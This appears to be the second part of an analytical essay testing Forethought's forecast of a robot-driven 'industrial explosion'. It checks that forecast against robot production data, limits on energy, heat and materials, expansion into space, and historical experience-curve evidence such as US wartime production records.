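A reader of Part 1 found this hard to believe and asked who would be buying a car every other day. Another replied that factories can multiply whether or not consumers want what they make, for instance in an arms race. The first reader agreed that this was possible but thought it a very particular scenario rather than the normal course of an economy. That seems a fair objection to a forecast, but it has less force against an estimate of the highest speed that technology allows, since low reinvestment would be a choice. Even with the reinvested share fixed at half, consumption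 would double as often as output, so consumers would not have to go without for long.

### Robots made in 2025

The counts of actual robots come from Denain and Rivière (2026) at the research organisation Epoch AI. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, they estimated how many robots of each type manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast production had grown since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
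|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The six-month doubling time for humanoid production is not a reliable trend. Production is easy to double when it starts at a few hundred robots, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing rather than for work. If the trend continued through 2026, manufacturers would make about 64,000 humanoids this year, and the total ever made would pass Forethought's figure of 100,000, but that would hardly affect the calculation. Robotic arms already do real work in factories, and their growth is the slowest of all.

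Robot production could speed up if robots suddenly became much more useful. Denain and Rivière studied how quickly manufacturers have responded to sudden demand, mostly in war. US fighter plane production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it, doubling every eight months. The yearly growth factor for Soviet tank production rose from 1.32 to 1.91. In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. The same acceleration would cut the doubling time to five to eight months for four-legged robots, and to 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

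The range of 1.4 to 2.2 leaves out their extremes. US synthetic rubber production had barely been growing, and then more than quadrupled each year. World production of small piloted attack drones sped up by only a fifth because of the war in Ukraine. The wartime figures are also for single products, made in factories that had been making something else. The US could double its fighter planes in eight months partly because it stopped making cars. A whole economy can't grow this way, because there is no other economy whose factories it could convert.

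Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and workers run the expansion and mostly leave out robots that build robots, so their figures are most useful for estimating how many robots would exist when an industrial explosion began. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. New factories take six to nine months to build in China and over two years in most Western countries. Precision gears for the joints would run short first, since current world output is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. In the more ambitious case, the total ever made might approach ten million, the larger starting number used in the previous section.

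### Humanoids or all of industry?

Most of the 100,000 humanoids in Forethought's count are not workers. The count includes 27,000 of SoftBank's Pepper robots, 19,000 of its Nao robots, and 53,000 companion robots that firms shipped in 2022, some of which may already be counted among the Peppers and Naos. Forethought meant the number as an upper limit, and it is fine for that purpose.

A more serious problem is that the first doubling time is for industrial equipment as a whole, not humanoids. Forethought gets its one year from the entire capital stock of US manufacturing, and Binder gets a similar figure for the whole industrial system. Firms with human workers could probably double the number of humanoids from 100,000 to 200,000 in less than a year. If the one-year doubling time is for all industrial equipment, the room for growth should also be calculated for all industrial equipment.

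Energy use has much less room to grow. The world now uses about 18 terawatts, or 1.8 × 10^13 watts, and Forethought's ceiling is 10^16 watts. Energy use can therefore grow by a factor of about 560, which is about nine doublings rather than nine orders of magnitude. The table applies the formula from the previous section to this starting point and two in between, assuming the first doubling takes one year. These calculations use only the figures above, and none of the sources makes this comparison.

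| Starting stock | Room for growth | Final doubling time, b = 3 | Final doubling time, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 humanoids | 1,000,000,000-fold | 8.8 hours | 5.8 days |
| 50 million robots of all types made in 2025 | 2,000,000-fold | 2.9 days | 20 days |
| The machinery industry | 8,900-fold | 18 days | 59 days |
| All energy use | 560-fold | 44 days | 103 days |

The machinery row allows for the change in the mix of industries. Machinery's share of output would grow sixteenfold on the way to Binder's fastest mix, so the industry has sixteen times as much room as the economy around it. (Binder warns against taking these shares too literally, because relative prices would change.)

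If all energy use is the right measure, the sceptic is mostly right. Robots would reach monthly doublings before they ran out of room only if b were below about 2.5, weekly doublings only below 1.6, and daily doublings only below 1.1. If the count starts with humanoids instead, the limits are 8.3, 5.2 and 3.5.

Energy use is only a rough substitute for cumulative production. For old products, it probably overstates how much cumulative production can still grow. Most of the machine tools ever made are now scrap, but engineers learned from those too. If three had been made for every one still in use, the total could grow only about 190-fold, and the final doubling time would be 64 days for a b of 3. Counting the energy that heats homes and moves commuters causes the opposite error, because an industrial explosion could grow for a while by diverting energy from such uses.

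The argument for counting humanoids is that they are a new product, near the start of their experience curve. Other machines that a robot economy would use may also be near the start of theirs. Forethought expects large gains once designers no longer have to fit equipment to human bodies, and a machine tool built for a robot could differ enough from today's to start its own experience curve.

The count of robots need not start with humanoids. A commenter on Forethought's post pointed out that many existing machines lack only better AI. Tesla's cars could all drive themselves if human-level AI existed today, and there are plenty of drones. If these count as robots, the starting number is many millions, even before considering mines and power stations.

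The reason to count all of industry is that robots and data centres together make up only about 2% of output in Binder's fastest mix. If both became free while everything else improved along the 560-fold curve, the final doubling time with b = 3 would still be between 43 and 44 days. There is also little sign that old industries have been learning to copy themselves faster. The potential growth described in the previous section has fallen by more than half since 1947, though firms had little reason to prevent the decline.

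The case for counting all of industry, or at least its machinery, seems stronger. New designs could still change this, but a new kind of smelter doesn't help until it is cheaper to copy than the old kind, which has been improved for more than a century. The nine orders of magnitude of room for growth in humanoids would be the right figure only if new products replaced almost all of industry's current equipment and then kept improving.

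## Physical estimates of how many robots the earth could run

The room for growth depends on the same ceiling of 10^16 watts whether the count starts from 100,000 humanoids or from all the energy people use today. That is 5% of the sunlight reaching the earth, which Forethought puts at 2 × 10^17 watts. If each robot used 100 watts, as a human body does, that much power would run 10^14 robots, about 12,000 for every person alive or two for every three square metres of land.

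### How much sunlight machines could collect

The figure for sunlight is slightly high. The earth intercepts about 1,360 watts for each square metre of its disc, or 1.7 × 10^17 watts in total, and reflects 29% of that back into space. Taking 5% would still require a very large area of solar panels, because they produce nothing at night and convert only part of the light that falls on them. In Binder's design for a fast-growing solar power system, a sunny site receives 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The panel turns a quarter of this into electricity, and dust, heat and wiring take a fifth of the result, which leaves 40 watts. At that rate, collecting 10^16 watts would take 250 million square kilometres of panels, or half the surface of the earth. The continents, including Antarctica, cover only 149 million square kilometres, so the remaining panels would have to float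 on more than a quarter of the oceans.

More efficient solar panels would need less land. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has written about the economics of advanced AI, noted in 2020 that the best laboratory cells converted 39% of ordinary sunlight. If mass-produced panels reached 50%, they could generate 10^16 watts from about five sixths of the earth's land.

Binder estimates the ceiling at 6 petawatts (6 × 10^15 watts), which his system would deliver if it covered all land. Shulman estimated in 2020 that the best laboratory cells could supply about a thousand times present energy use if they covered the whole earth.

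| Estimate | What it assumes | Power | Multiple of today's use | Robots at 100 watts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | Panels on all land | 6 petawatts | 330 | 60 trillion |
| Forethought | 5% of all sunlight | 10 petawatts | 560 | 100 trillion |
| Shulman | Panels on the whole earth | 18 petawatts | 1,000 | 180 trillion |

The highest estimate is only three times the lowest, and most of the difference comes from how they treat the oceans. Binder's and Shulman's figures per square metre are close, at 40 watts and about 35. Firms already float solar panels on reservoirs, which one analyst says adds 10 to 15% or more to the cost, but the open sea is rougher and more remote. Shulman thought floating platforms at sea would make sense only after a vast economic expansion, and an industrial explosion would be an expansion of that kind.

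The agreement between Forethought and Shulman is weaker evidence than it looks because their calculations are nearly the same. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a podcast interview released before Forethought's note, Shulman took 5 or 10% of the same 2 × 10^17 watts, assumed the same 100 watts per body, and arrived at 10,000 human-sized robots per person. Binder's estimate is a better check because he built it up from the layers of a panel. Forethought also says in a footnote that world energy use could grow by three to four orders of magnitude, but its own ceiling allows only 2.7 orders of magnitude, and four would take all the sunlight that reaches the earth.

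Plants store only about 10^14 watts of solar energy, a hundredth of Forethought's ceiling. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that little grows in most of the ocean because nutrients sink out of the sunlit water and plants cannot pump them back up. About a third of the land is desert, and even the most efficient plants convert only 3 to 6% of the light they receive. Solar panels need neither nutrients nor rain, so the small share of sunlight that plants capture is weak evidence of how much panels could capture.

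### How much power a robot would need

The human body runs on about 100 watts, so that can be enough for a machine with human abilities, but robots may need far more. Binder assumes that the field robots installing his panels would use roughly a kilowatt each. Their computing could add about 700 watts, which is what an H100 AI chip draws. Shulman thinks the H100 performs roughly as many calculations per second as a human brain, which uses 20 watts. If each robot used 1,700 watts in total, Forethought's ceiling would fall from 100 trillion robots to 6 trillion.

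Engineers could probably cut the power robots use for computing much further than the power they use for movement. The physicist Thomas Murphy points out in *Limits to economic growth* that electric motors are already 80 to 90% efficient, and he expects much less than a tenfold improvement in most uses of energy. Making robots lighter or smaller could still save power. Shulman mentions insect-sized machines, which would increase the number of robots more than the amount of work they could do.

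Robots would also have to share the energy with mines, smelters and factories, and 10^14 robots at 100 watts each would leave none for industry. People today use about 2,250 watts each, more than twenty times what their bodies need. If each robot and the industry supporting it needed the same amount, 10^16 watts would be enough for about 4.4 trillion robots, though a robot economy might use energy quite differently. These corrections lower the ceiling by a factor of about 20, which would lengthen the final doubling time less than threefold if b is 3.

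### The heat limit

Robots need not run on sunlight. Shulman says that nuclear fission alone could supply a very large amount of energy, and fusion might do the same if it worked. But nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat, and nuclear power adds heat that the earth would not otherwise have received. Generating 10^16 watts this way would add about 20 watts of heat per square metre of the earth's surface. By comparison, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps roughly 4 watts per square metre. According to Murphy, the earth currently takes in about 1 watt per square metre more than it gives off.

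A warmer planet radiates more, so the temperature rises until the heat leaving matches the heat coming in. Murphy gives a simple formula for where it settles:

T = ((S(1 − a) + p) / 4σ)^(1/4) + 33

Here T is the average surface temperature in kelvin, S is the sunlight reaching the earth (1,360 watts per square metre of the earth's disc), a is the share of sunlight that the earth reflects (29%), and p is the heat that people add, divided by the area of the disc. The constant σ relates temperature to radiation. The 4 is there because a sphere has four times the area of its disc, and the 33 accounts for the greenhouse effect. Without added heat, the formula gives 288 kelvin, or 15°C. Adding 10^16 watts makes p about 78 and raises the temperature by 5°C.

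The true warming would probably be larger, because the formula holds the greenhouse effect constant. Warmer air, for example, holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Climate scientists usually expect about 3°C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 4 watts per square metre. At the same ratio, 20 watts per square metre would bring about 15°C. The ratio may not hold for such a large change, but 10^16 watts of nuclear power would clearly make much of the earth unbearable for people.

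The next table shows how much heat machines could add for a given amount of warming, first using Murphy's formula and then assuming 3°C of warming for every 4 watts per square metre.

| Warming | Added heat without feedbacks | Added heat with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 1.9 petawatts | 0.7 petawatts |
| 2°C | 3.9 petawatts | 1.4 petawatts |
| 5°C | 9.9 petawatts | 3.4 petawatts |

If people accepted 2°C of warming on top of what greenhouse gases cause, nuclear-powered robots could use about 1.4 petawatts, a seventh of Forethought's ceiling. Forethought puts the limit on heat much higher, warning that the earth would become uninhabitable if it produced significantly more energy than it receives from the sun. But Murphy's formula gives an average temperature of 63°C even if people produced only as much heat as the earth absorbs from sunlight.

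### Solar panels and heat

Solar power is much better in this respect, because the sunlight that panels turn into electricity would mostly have become heat anyway. The electricity becomes heat later, perhaps somewhere else. But panels are often darker than the ground beneath them, so the earth reflects less light. If a panel absorbs ten percentage points more of the light than the soil did, then at Binder's sunny site it would add 20 watts of heat per square metre while delivering 40 watts of electricity. On bright sand, where the difference might be 25 points, it would add 50 watts of heat. Using the same amount of electricity from a nuclear plant would add 40 watts, not counting the heat lost at the plant.

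Shulman noted in 2020 that solar panels reflect about as much light as the earth as a whole does, and thought the main danger was covering ice and snow with them. Builders could offset the extra heat with bright surfaces elsewhere. Panels at sea would add little heat because open water is already dark, but the sea is among the most expensive places to build. Deserts are cheap and sunny, but panels there would need the most offsetting.

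Brighter surfaces could offset nuclear heat too, so the heat limit is not absolute. To balance 10^16 watts, the whole planet would have to reflect 35% of sunlight instead of 29%, which would leave less light for plants. In its introduction to the interview, 80,000 Hours describes waste heat as the physical limit that is hardest to engineer around, but Shulman himself names it specifically as the limit on nuclear power. He says that if heat also became the limit on industry in general, it would be a global problem like climate change. Countries might then need heat quotas, which they could share out by population.

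### A ceiling for a planet people can live on

Even if the heat were harmless, covering the continents with panels would leave no room for farms, forests or cities. If builders covered only deserts, which make up about a third of the land, Binder's panels would provide 2 petawatts. If those panels absorbed ten percentage points more light than the sand, they would add a petawatt of heat and warm the earth by about 1.5°C, unless builders offset the heat elsewhere.

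Land and heat both suggest a ceiling of one to two petawatts if people want to keep living on earth much as they do now. That is enough for 10 to 20 trillion robots at 100 watts each, or about a trillion at 1.7 kilowatts. Growth from today's total energy use to 1.4 petawatts would be only 75-fold, or about six doublings. If the first doubling takes a year and b is 3, the last would take nearly three months, compared with six weeks under Forethought's ceiling.

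This lower ceiling would limit growth only if people or their governments enforced it, because the higher ceilings remain physically possible. One commenter on Forethought's post doubted that any rainforest would survive an industrial explosion, because rival states might not dare to leave resources unused. But Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a very rich society could keep its oceans empty if it wanted to, and move energy-intensive industries into space.

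### Murphy's argument against endless growth

Murphy uses his formula to show that growth in energy use must end. Energy use has typically grown by 2 to 3% a year over the past century. At 2.3% a year, it grows tenfold each century, so it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the earth in just over 400 years. The earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water at about the same time. Murphy does not expect this to happen and thinks energy use is more likely to peak within decades, as fossil fuels run down.

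Murphy also doubts that the economy could keep growing for long on a fixed supply of energy. All further growth would have to come from things that use few physical resources, such as counselling or art. Energy, food and materials would become an ever smaller share of spending, until one person could afford to buy them all and raise the price. He concludes that the price of necessities would eventually stop falling, and that the rest of the economy would then stop growing too.

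The argument shows that there is a ceiling, which Forethought accepts, but the ceiling doesn't limit how fast robots could double before reaching it. Energy use would take about 275 years to reach 10^16 watts if it grew 2.3% a year, but nine years if it doubled every year.

### Metals for the power system

Forethought expects energy to run out before materials do. Binder tested this for his solar power system by comparing the mass of each element it contains with known deposits. *Reserves* are deposits that miners could work profitably today, and *resources* also include known or likely deposits that might become worth mining later. The last column shows his figure for reserves divided by the amount the system needs.

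| Element | Needed for 1 petawatt (million tonnes) | Reserves | Resources | Power at which reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 3.1 | at most 0.19 | no figure | 60 terawatts |
| Iodine | 91 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 | 70 terawatts |
| Tin | 12 | 6 | no figure | 480 terawatts |
| Nickel | 259 | 140 | at least 350 | 540 terawatts |
| Copper | 884 | 980 | 1,500 | 1,100 terawatts |
| Iron | 27,500 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 | 3,200 terawatts |

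Binder concludes that caesium and iodine run short around 100 terawatts, tin near a petawatt, and copper only once panels cover most of the land. By his own figures, though, the system would use up all known copper resources, not just reserves, at 1.7 petawatts, when panels covered a little over a quarter of the land. Nickel resources would run out even sooner if they are no larger than the minimum he lists. These amounts also assume that robots recycle nearly all the metal, since Binder designed the panels to last only a year.

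Growth could continue even if known deposits ran out. Binder notes that iodine can come from seawater at a higher cost. His panels use caesium only in the light-absorbing layer, and he expects that designs without it are possible. Aluminium could replace copper in some cables, as it already does in his long-distance lines. Shulman adds that with more energy and better methods, miners can use poorer ores. Miners already process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper.

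### Metals for the robots themselves

The power system is only part of what robots would have to build. If each robot weighed 50 kilograms, 10^14 of them would weigh 5 trillion tonnes. A commenter on Forethought's post put the mass of everything people have built at 1.1 trillion tonnes. If the robots were mostly steel, they would need nearly twenty times the iron in Binder's figure for resources, which would be enough for about 5 trillion robots with nothing left over for factories. (None of the sources makes this comparison.)

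Forethought argues that something with the abilities of a humanoid robot would not have to contain much metal, because the human body consists mostly of carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and other abundant elements. This is a good argument about the most advanced technology possible, but robots built in the next few decades will need metal for motors, wiring and gears. Forethought accepts that materials could hold back growth along the way. Iron and aluminium are also common in ordinary rock, so robots would not run out of them, but extracting each tonne from rock would take more energy than it does from ore.

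Materials seem to be a question of cost and substitution if the ceiling is one or two petawatts. But they could limit a population of 10^14 human-sized robots as seriously as energy does, unless robot bodies came to resemble living ones.

### Does past growth show that resources will not run out?

Forethought argues that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have always got around them by using less, switching to other materials or improving mining. It adds that predictions that shortages would stop growth have often been wrong. Much of the discussion under the post is about whether this record is relevant to an industrial explosion.

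One commenter pointed out that for most of history, the supply of land kept populations close to the largest number it could feed. With unlimited good land, people would have multiplied much faster, so a resource did hold back growth. Davidson replied that he was thinking of the past few hundred years, when societies have spent only a minority of their income on raw materials. If materials had strictly limited growth, he argued, societies would have spent nearly all their income on getting more of them. He said it was up to sceptics to explain why a shortage would appear just when there was far more labour and equipment for mining.

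The commenter then asked how much the record of past growth can prove. The economy has grown by four to five orders of magnitude in the past 10,000 years, so it would be surprising if resources stopped growth within the next order of magnitude, but not particularly surprising if they did so within the next three. Energy use would have to grow by 2.7 orders of magnitude to reach Forethought's ceiling, so the record gives only moderate support for growth continuing that far. Murphy goes further and thinks past success is a poor guide, because people use up the most accessible deposits first and the earth has never had to supply eight billion people.

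Another critic argued from basic economics that if robots make labour cheap, the land, capital and raw materials that labour needs will become scarce and their prices will soar, making estimates of how fast robots could double irrelevant. Davidson answered that his first doubling time already includes the cost of materials, because it measures how quickly equipment produces value, and some of that value can be newly mined ore. He said prices would rise as deposits ran down and fall as people innovated, and he saw no reason to expect innovation to do worse than it has in the past.

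The critic replied that mining is slow. Getting from exploration to a finished feasibility study takes over a decade, planning and permits take another 1.8 years, and construction takes 2.6 years. The critic also asked who would finance a mine if AI drove up interest rates. Davidson asked how much of the delay was bureaucracy, and how much faster the work could go if robots worked day and night and spent ten times as much. He also argued that the number of mines could double yearly even if each took three years to build, because builders could open eight times as many every three years if they put more of their labour into mining. He expected very high returns to attract investment, and said robots could build the equipment themselves and make it less durable.

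Davidson's answer works for yearly doublings but not for very fast ones. If the economy doubled every month and a mine took only one year to build, the mine would open in an economy 4,096 times larger than the one that began it. If the economy doubled every week, it would be more than a thousand trillion times larger. So robots would have to open mines within weeks, or build most of them in advance while growth was still slow. The decade of exploration is less of a problem at first, because known reserves of the elements in Binder's table, apart from caesium and iodine, could support a solar power system more than twenty times as large as the world's present energy use.

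In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of arguments for and against very rapid growth, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) complain that people who cite physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow. They define explosive growth as roughly 30% a year. If energy use grew in step with output, an economy could grow at that rate for 24 years before reaching Forethought's ceiling, and for about 16 years before reaching 1.4 petawatts. Physical limits are therefore a weak objection to growth of 30% a year. They matter more for weekly or monthly doublings, which robots could reach only after using up much of the available room.

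### Beyond the earth

Forethought expects growth to slow when robots run short of matter and energy on earth, until they can expand into space. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat, which would be room for another 31 doublings. With nine orders of magnitude of growth on earth and a b of 10, the doubling time would fall only to 46 days. By the same formula, the extra room in space would reduce it to about five days.

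But the formula leaves out distance. A trip to Mars takes around six months, and an economy that doubled every week would grow 67-million-fold in that time. Ships from earth could not carry equipment fast enough to keep up. Machines in space would have to multiply using local materials, and even then growth would slow once they had filled the places nearby. A commenter on Forethought's post observed that the volume a population can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is slower than any steady doubling.

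The first machines would still have to come from earth. Lifting a kilogram out of the earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules, and real rockets need much more. A commenter estimated that making a kilogram of industrial machinery takes about 100 megajoules, so even perfectly efficient rockets would add more than half to the energy needed for each machine. That is a strong reason to send a small factory that can copy itself. Engineers have published designs for such factories on the moon and on asteroids, but the same commenter said they mostly leave out electronics. Robots there would have to import chips from earth or reproduce a very long supply chain without air, water or existing industry.

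Once robots on earth were doubling every week, they would run out of room within a month, so self-copying factories would have to be working in space well before then. A country that reached space early could gain a lasting advantage. Shulman describes one whose machines double twelve times in a year and occupy the asteroids before rivals catch up. The Outer Space Treaty treats space as common to all, but he doubts that rivals could remove the machines by force.

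Shulman notes that computer chips have little reason to be on earth, since they can send their results back by radio, and that moving them off the planet would free power for robots that have to stay. Robots that build houses or look after people would still have to work on earth, within its limits on heat and land.

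## Historical cost data: how much each doubling of production helps

Even if the earth had room for trillions of robots, their number might never double quickly if manufacturers learned little about cutting costs as they built more. The number b, which is how many times production must double to halve unit cost, measures this learning. It affects the final doubling time more than the maximum number of robots does. Forethought says it has no trustworthy data on b for robots, so it collected values from other industries. The table lists these values and adds the fall in cost per doubling that each implies.

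| Sector | b | Fall in cost per doubling | What doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7 to 50% | Units made |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24 to 50% | Units made |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% | Units made |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13 to 29% | Units made |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% | Research spending |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | Research spending |
| Moore's law (computer chips) | 0.2 | 97% | Research spending |
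| Robots | 1 | 50% | Units made |

Forethought took its range of 1 to 5 for robots from these figures, with 3 as the middle case. The ranges within a sector are very wide. At the slow end for chemicals, manufacturers have to increase their cumulative production about a thousandfold to halve the cost. The table also has no row for machine tools, steel or construction, which would make up much of an economy that copies itself.

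The values for chemicals, hardware, energy and electrical goods come from Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik's *Statistical basis for predicting technological progress* (2013). The paper uses past records of cost and production to compare how well several formulas, including Wright's law, would have predicted later costs from earlier ones. It tests forecasts, and a formula can forecast well even if production isn't the cause of the fall in cost.

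### Units made and money spent on research

For agriculture, the whole economy and Moore's law, Forethought relies on Bloom and colleagues (2020), who counted research spending rather than units made. The 3 for the whole economy means that total research spending had to double three times before costs halved. To apply this to robots, Forethought assumes that total research on robots would double whenever the number of robots did, because twice as many robots would provide twice as much data and twice as many chances to experiment.

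That seems reasonable for experiments but less so for thinking. Forethought expects AI to multiply the supply of thinking before the industrial explosion starts, so research might already be far along and then grow more slowly than the robots. If research doubled only once for every two doublings of the robots, a b of 3 would become 6.

Computer chips are the extreme case, and Forethought calls Moore's law an outlier and leaves it out of its range. A commenter on Forethought's post questioned the b of 0.2 for chips. Relying on an AI system's answer, the commenter suggested that the cost of a transistor has fallen by 20 to 30% each time the number ever made has doubled, which is a b of two or three. Both figures could be right. If b is 0.2 for research spending and 2 for units, the number of transistors made must have doubled ten times for every doubling of research. That could happen because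 engineers kept shrinking transistors, so a chip of the same size held more of them every year. Makers of robots that have to lift steel beams can't shrink them in the same way, at least before the stage that Forethought calls nanotechnology.

### What robot prices suggest

Forethought's value of 1 for robots comes from ARK Invest, an investment firm that does not provide the raw data. Forethought also cites, for a different purpose, the bank Goldman Sachs, which estimates that robot costs have recently fallen by 40% a year. The bank had forecast a fall of only 15 to 20% a year.

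We can convert a yearly fall in cost into a value of b if we know how fast production was growing. If costs fall 40% a year, they halve in about 1.4 years. According to Denain and Rivière, yearly production of humanoids has recently doubled every six months. If that growth is steady, cumulative production doubles equally fast, so costs halve after about 2.7 doublings. If costs fell 15 to 20% a year instead, they would halve after six to nine doublings.

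The estimate of 2.7 is close to Forethought's middle case, but it is weak evidence because it combines a recent fall in cost with the short and unreliable production trend for humanoids. It also depends heavily on which robots one counts. The most recent doubling of the world's robots of all kinds took six years. Pairing that with the 40% fall in cost would give a b of 0.2, as low as for computer chips, but only because the costs and quantities would be for different machines.

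### Progress with production or progress with time?

Suppose the production of some machine grows by 15% a year while its cost falls by 5% a year. The cost then halves about every three doublings of production, or about every 14 years. Both descriptions fit the data as long as production keeps growing at the same rate. But if production doubled every week, the first would predict that the cost halves about every three weeks, and the second that it still takes about 14 years.

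Researchers often call a steady yearly fall in cost a generalised Moore's law, after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that this pattern and Wright's law may be compatible. According to a summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law did almost as well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on production were only slightly better than those based on time. In the vast majority of cases, both missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

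So we can't tell from most cost records whether production causes costs to fall. The records can also mislead, as the economist William Nordhaus explained in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014), where he criticised economists who put experience curves into models of energy and climate policy. When a product gets cheaper, people buy more of it, so lower costs lead to more production as well as the other way round. Some improvements also come from outside the industry, for instance when a machine-builder benefits from better computers.

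His model has four quantities. Let a be the yearly rate at which cost would fall with no help from production, and w the true effect of experience, so that 1% more cumulative production lowers cost by w%. Let d be the rate at which demand would grow at constant prices, and e the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If everything grows steadily, someone who plots cost against cumulative production will measure an effect of

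(a + wd) / (d + ea)

The measured b is one divided by this number. Now suppose that experience has no effect at all, so w is zero. Cost falls by 5% a year for outside reasons, demand grows by 10% a year, and a price cut of 1% raises sales by 1%. Production then grows by 15% a year, the measured effect is 5/15, and b comes out as 3. That is exactly Forethought's middle case, in an industry where making more would not lower the cost at all. (The numbers are invented.)

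Estimating the effects of time and production together usually fails to separate them. When production grows exponentially, cumulative production rises so smoothly that its effect is almost indistinguishable from that of time. When Nordhaus added a time trend to estimates from his own data, the estimated effect of cumulative production often changed more than tenfold.

### Production in the Second World War

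Separating the two effects requires an industry whose production shot up and then collapsed for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found such a case in American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what they needed on the battlefield. In 1940, price was one of the government's twelve criteria for placing contracts. By March 1942, the government had cut the list to three, with speed of delivery first and price no longer included.

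Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and cut production sharply by the following spring. The hours of labour per car fell almost throughout, even as monthly production dropped. This suggests that the labour needed per car depends more on the total made so far than on the number made each month, although the pattern would also fit steady improvement over time.

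Lafond and colleagues therefore pooled many products. They collected three sets of records:

- monthly hours of labour per unit for 152 series, mostly aircraft at particular plants, along with ships and Ford vehicles
- an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives
- monthly indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department

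They then estimated how much of the fall in cost came with experience and how much with time. The values of b in the table are converted from their estimates.

| Records | Share of the fall due to time | b if experience gets all the credit | b if time is counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour | 33% | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Unit costs | 60% | 10 | 18 |
| Contract prices | 54% | 5.3 | 9.4 |

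The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022), concludes that experience and outside progress were both important, roughly equally so. Military demand did lower costs, which is evidence that production has an effect. But the results also count against Forethought's middle case, because none of the six values is as low as 3, and only the two for hours of labour are below 5.

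Those two are probably the least relevant to robots, because firms can save labour by adding equipment that robots would have to copy. Lafond and colleagues cite Thompson's study of the Liberty ships, cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers during the war. He found that labour productivity improved mostly because the yards had more equipment, and that earlier studies had greatly overestimated how much the builders learned. The unit costs and contract prices include equipment, and they fell much more slowly.

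Another reason for the difference is that the labour records come mostly from the aircraft industry, which was improving quickly, while the unit costs come from a source meant to list all munitions and cover a wider range of products. This suggests a bias in the evidence for experience curves generally, since researchers may be more likely to have long records for products that became famous by getting cheap. The worst results were for old products. The Quartermaster Corps bought ordinary goods such as clothing, which factories had made in large quantities long before the war, and the prices it paid rose as production grew. Lafond and colleagues left the Corps out of their main estimate for contract prices because it was so unlike the others.

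But the estimates are rough. When Lafond and colleagues still counted time separately but compared levels of cost instead of monthly changes, b was 3.3 for hours of labour and 6.7 for contract prices. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappeared when they let each branch have its own time trend, though the margin of error was wide enough to include their main result. They also had to guess how much of each product firms had made before the war, and other guesses often gave time a larger share, up to about 70%.

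Wartime contracts may have slowed learning. The government renegotiated prices afterwards to leave firms a modest profit, so firms gained little by cutting costs. Factories also made fixed designs in large numbers, whereas robot builders could introduce a new design whenever they found a better one. Both differences suggest a lower b for robots than for wartime munitions, but we can't tell from the records how much lower.

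### What happens when there is little time

If part of the progress depends on time, a few years of explosive production would bring less improvement than the experience curve predicts. How much less depends on how fast production was growing when people measured the curve.

The machine whose production grows by 15% a year and whose cost falls by 5% has a measured b of 3. If half of that fall comes from experience and half from time, experience alone has a b of 6. After production has grown by nine orders of magnitude, the measured curve predicts a thousandfold fall in cost, but experience alone lowers cost only 32-fold. If the first doubling takes a year, this growth takes about seven and a half years, and the passage of time lowers cost by about another sixth. The total fall is then 38-fold, and the final doubling takes nine and a half days instead of the 8.8 hours predicted by the measured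 curve.

The next table does the same calculation with the wartime estimates.

| Records | Fall in cost if experience gets all the credit | Fall in cost if time is counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour | 190-fold | 250-fold |
| Unit costs | 7.6-fold | 5.8-fold |
| Contract prices | 50-fold | 14-fold |

For hours of labour, the correction goes the other way. Wartime firms were starting new products from nothing, and their cumulative production grew by about 20% a month, much faster than robots would multiply at first. Each doubling would therefore take longer in the early years of an industrial explosion than it did during the war. But the correction assumes that labour productivity would keep rising by nearly 30% a year independently of experience, as it did in these wartime records. Lafond and colleagues suspect that it rose so fast partly because firms were adding equipment.

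In all of these examples, the passage of time lowers cost very little per doubling once growth is very fast. When robots double every week, a trend of 5% a year lowers cost by only a tenth of a percent per doubling. Only the effect of experience is left, and a value of b measured in a slow-growing industry is too low for growth this fast.

However, the time trend stands for improvements that had no connection to the product in question, such as advances in science, better materials from suppliers, or methods borrowed from other industries. In an industrial explosion, all of those would speed up too. If every industry doubled its production at once, the progress attributed to time would depend on production, and the original b might be about right for the economy as a whole.

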